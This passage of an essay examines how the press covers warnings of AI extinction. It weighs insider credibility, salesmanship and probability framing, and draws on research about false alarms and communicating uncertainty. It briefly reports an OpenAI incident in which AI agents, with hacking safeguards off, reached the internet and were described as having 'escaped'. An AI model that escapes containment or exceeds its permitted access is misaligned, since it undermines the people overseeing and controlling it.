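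In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Philip Ball (2026) believes that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, were sincere, but doubts that they know more than anyone else about how the world might end. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to OpenAI's hacking incident, which anyone could have read about.

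Ball also objects to reports that the agents had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the system a route to the internet. His criticism of the framing holds even if every warning is sincere. "OpenAI failed to contain its agents" describes the same event as "AI agents escaped", but it identifies a company that a regulator could fine. Most people in Quinnipiac's poll also focused on human actions, with 52 percent more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own.

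### What insiders know

Ball recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders replied to the critics on the BBC program Newsnight, saying you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are worried.

Insiders know things that outsiders can't, as when OpenAI staff noticed the agents' odd behavior in May. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, he was describing his own employer's work in his own field, and few people are better placed to do that. His figure for the chance of extinction deserves less deference, because working at Anthropic helps him judge how fast AI is improving but helps him much less in predicting what governments will do or how systems far more capable than today's would behave.

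Some insiders also give up money to speak out. Coxon gave up his unvested shares in Anthropic, which would be strange if his warnings were a sales pitch. Bode replies that Coxon had already made a small fortune, which may be true but doesn't explain why he would give up more. Hubinger criticized Anthropic without leaving, which could mean that the company tolerates criticism or that it doesn't mind this particular kind.

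Making a sacrifice may also make a company more believable. The media analysis firm CARMA (2026) concluded that Anthropic's safety messages truly resonated only after the company clashed with the US government over export controls and military AI. This is suggestive, but a company's media reputation is not the same as public trust, and a public quarrel attracts attention whether or not the company sacrifices anything.

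A company that believes its own warnings should accept limits that bind it alone, so evidence of such limits could help show how much of a warning is salesmanship. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown requires little of Anthropic unless its rivals agree. OpenAI made some sacrifice when it paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, though it also had an embarrassing failure to fix.

If the companies sell shares, their prospectuses will provide another test of whether they believe their own warnings, because the law punishes companies that mislead investors. A company that warned the public about extinction but warned investors only about competition would give people reason to doubt its public warning. But lawyers list every risk they can think of, so one sentence about extinction in a prospectus would prove little. Internal messages about why an executive gave an interview would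 be better evidence.

Researchers could also test directly whether extinction warnings work as a sales pitch. They could show some corporate buyers a product description with an extinction warning from its maker, show others the same description without the warning, and ask both groups what they would pay. Nobody appears to have tried this. The headline experiments measured readers' concern, but Lennard's argument about distraction is that companies escape scrutiny. Counting hearings and investigations before and after September would test that better.

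### What a reader needs to judge a warning

In his Irish Times media column of September 22, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Hugh Linehan (2026) wrote that coverage of the AI debate leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". In the AP-NORC study, 62 percent of Americans said it is easy to tell fact from opinion, but only 37 percent said it is easy to know whether information is true. A forecast of extinction is even harder to judge because nobody can check it now.

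Readers can still judge a warning if they know who is giving it, what that person could gain or lose, what evidence it is based on, how likely the speaker thinks the harm is and by when, and who disagrees. All of this can fit in one paragraph. The example below is the author's own.

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend. He puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and he writes that the company has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Anthropic sells AI, so it could gain or lose from the attention. The estimate is his own judgment. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no ten-year limit. Critics think such numbers have no sound basis.

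Ball, one of those critics, wrote that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". But a probability can express a degree of belief without being based on a count of past cases, as bookmakers' odds do for an election that will happen only once. Still, a reader who is given only the number has no reasoning to dispute.

Reporters could ask a forecaster to break down his estimate of the risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he sees a 50 percent chance that somebody will build superintelligence within ten years, a 40 percent chance that its makers would then lose control of it, and a 50 percent chance that this would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 10 percent risk. A reader who puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at only 10 percent, but accepts the other two figures, gets 2 percent and can see that she and the forecaster disagree only about the first figure.

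### Crying wolf

Warnings about AI have recurred for some time. Serazio opens his article with the March 2023 open letter calling for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that such ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's need for capital. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) places them in a much longer history of dire predictions about supposedly dangerous advances. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) notes that civilization has survived every predicted technological apocalypse so far, but accepts that people should evaluate each prediction on its own reasoning.

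This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction to it. Disasters that people prevented also look like false alarms afterwards. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments acted on a warning.

Even so, some commentators are tired of the warnings. On December 6 Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, complained that the people who give them never seem able to name projects or companies to shut down. A picture caption in the column described an appeal by technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, as that week's "doomsday klaxon". That warning came with a specific remedy. If ordinary readers react the same way, weariness with extinction warnings will also weaken warnings that people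 can act on, but one column can't show whether they do.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that expected deaths from tornadoes were 12 to 29 percent higher in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This is what one would expect if people learn to ignore warnings.

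Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and reached a different conclusion. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they would protect themselves, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who say they take shelter may not always do so, which makes the deaths in the other study stronger evidence of behavior. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

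In a controlled experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly lower rates made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

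Climate forecasts are closer to AI warnings because their deadlines are years away. *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970, 48 of which had already passed their dates. It argued that such failures damage the credibility of climate science, but did not measure trust. Trust in climate scientists has held up in the Reuters Institute's surveys since 2022, so the expired predictions have not destroyed it.

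Giving a probability protects a forecaster from some of this damage, at least with careful readers. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade is right and that there is no risk at all. Humanity's chance of surviving the decade is 90 percent if he is right and 100 percent if there is no risk. After ten years without a catastrophe, the reader should lower the chance that he was right from 50 percent to about 47 percent (0.45 divided by 0.95). If he had said that extinction within the decade was certain, she should lower it to zero. But many people will remember only that a scientist said AI would kill everyone, and headlines that leave out the odds make this more likely.

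### Odds, ranges and disagreement

Journalists sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty makes a source look weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Putting a range around a number lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

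Acknowledging uncertainty can raise trust, within limits. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe and colleagues (2019) gave a national sample of Americans predictions about sea-level rise. People who also saw the best and worst cases trusted the scientists more. The gain in trust disappeared when participants also read that unpredictable storm surges meant the full extent of the damage could not be forecast.

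*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that in earlier experiments, reporting error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reporting disagreement between experts mostly had negative effects. Uncertainty about extinction from AI is largely disagreement between experts. Their estimates differ enormously, and nobody can put firm limits on the best and worst cases, as scientists can for sea levels. Reporting the dispute honestly will probably make each expert in it less persuasive. Leaving it out would keep the warning persuasive for now, but the newspaper would risk losing readers' trust when they found out how many experts had disagreed.

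These are inferences from other subjects. Nobody appears to have tested how repeated AI warnings affect trust, or whether stating odds and disagreement changes that effect. An experiment could give two groups the same series of warnings over a few months, with odds, reasons and the main objections included for only one group. Researchers would then ask both groups separate questions about their trust in the newspaper, the person giving the warning and the government. A cheaper first step would be for Quinnipiac to repeat its question about the leaders of AI companies next year with the same wording.
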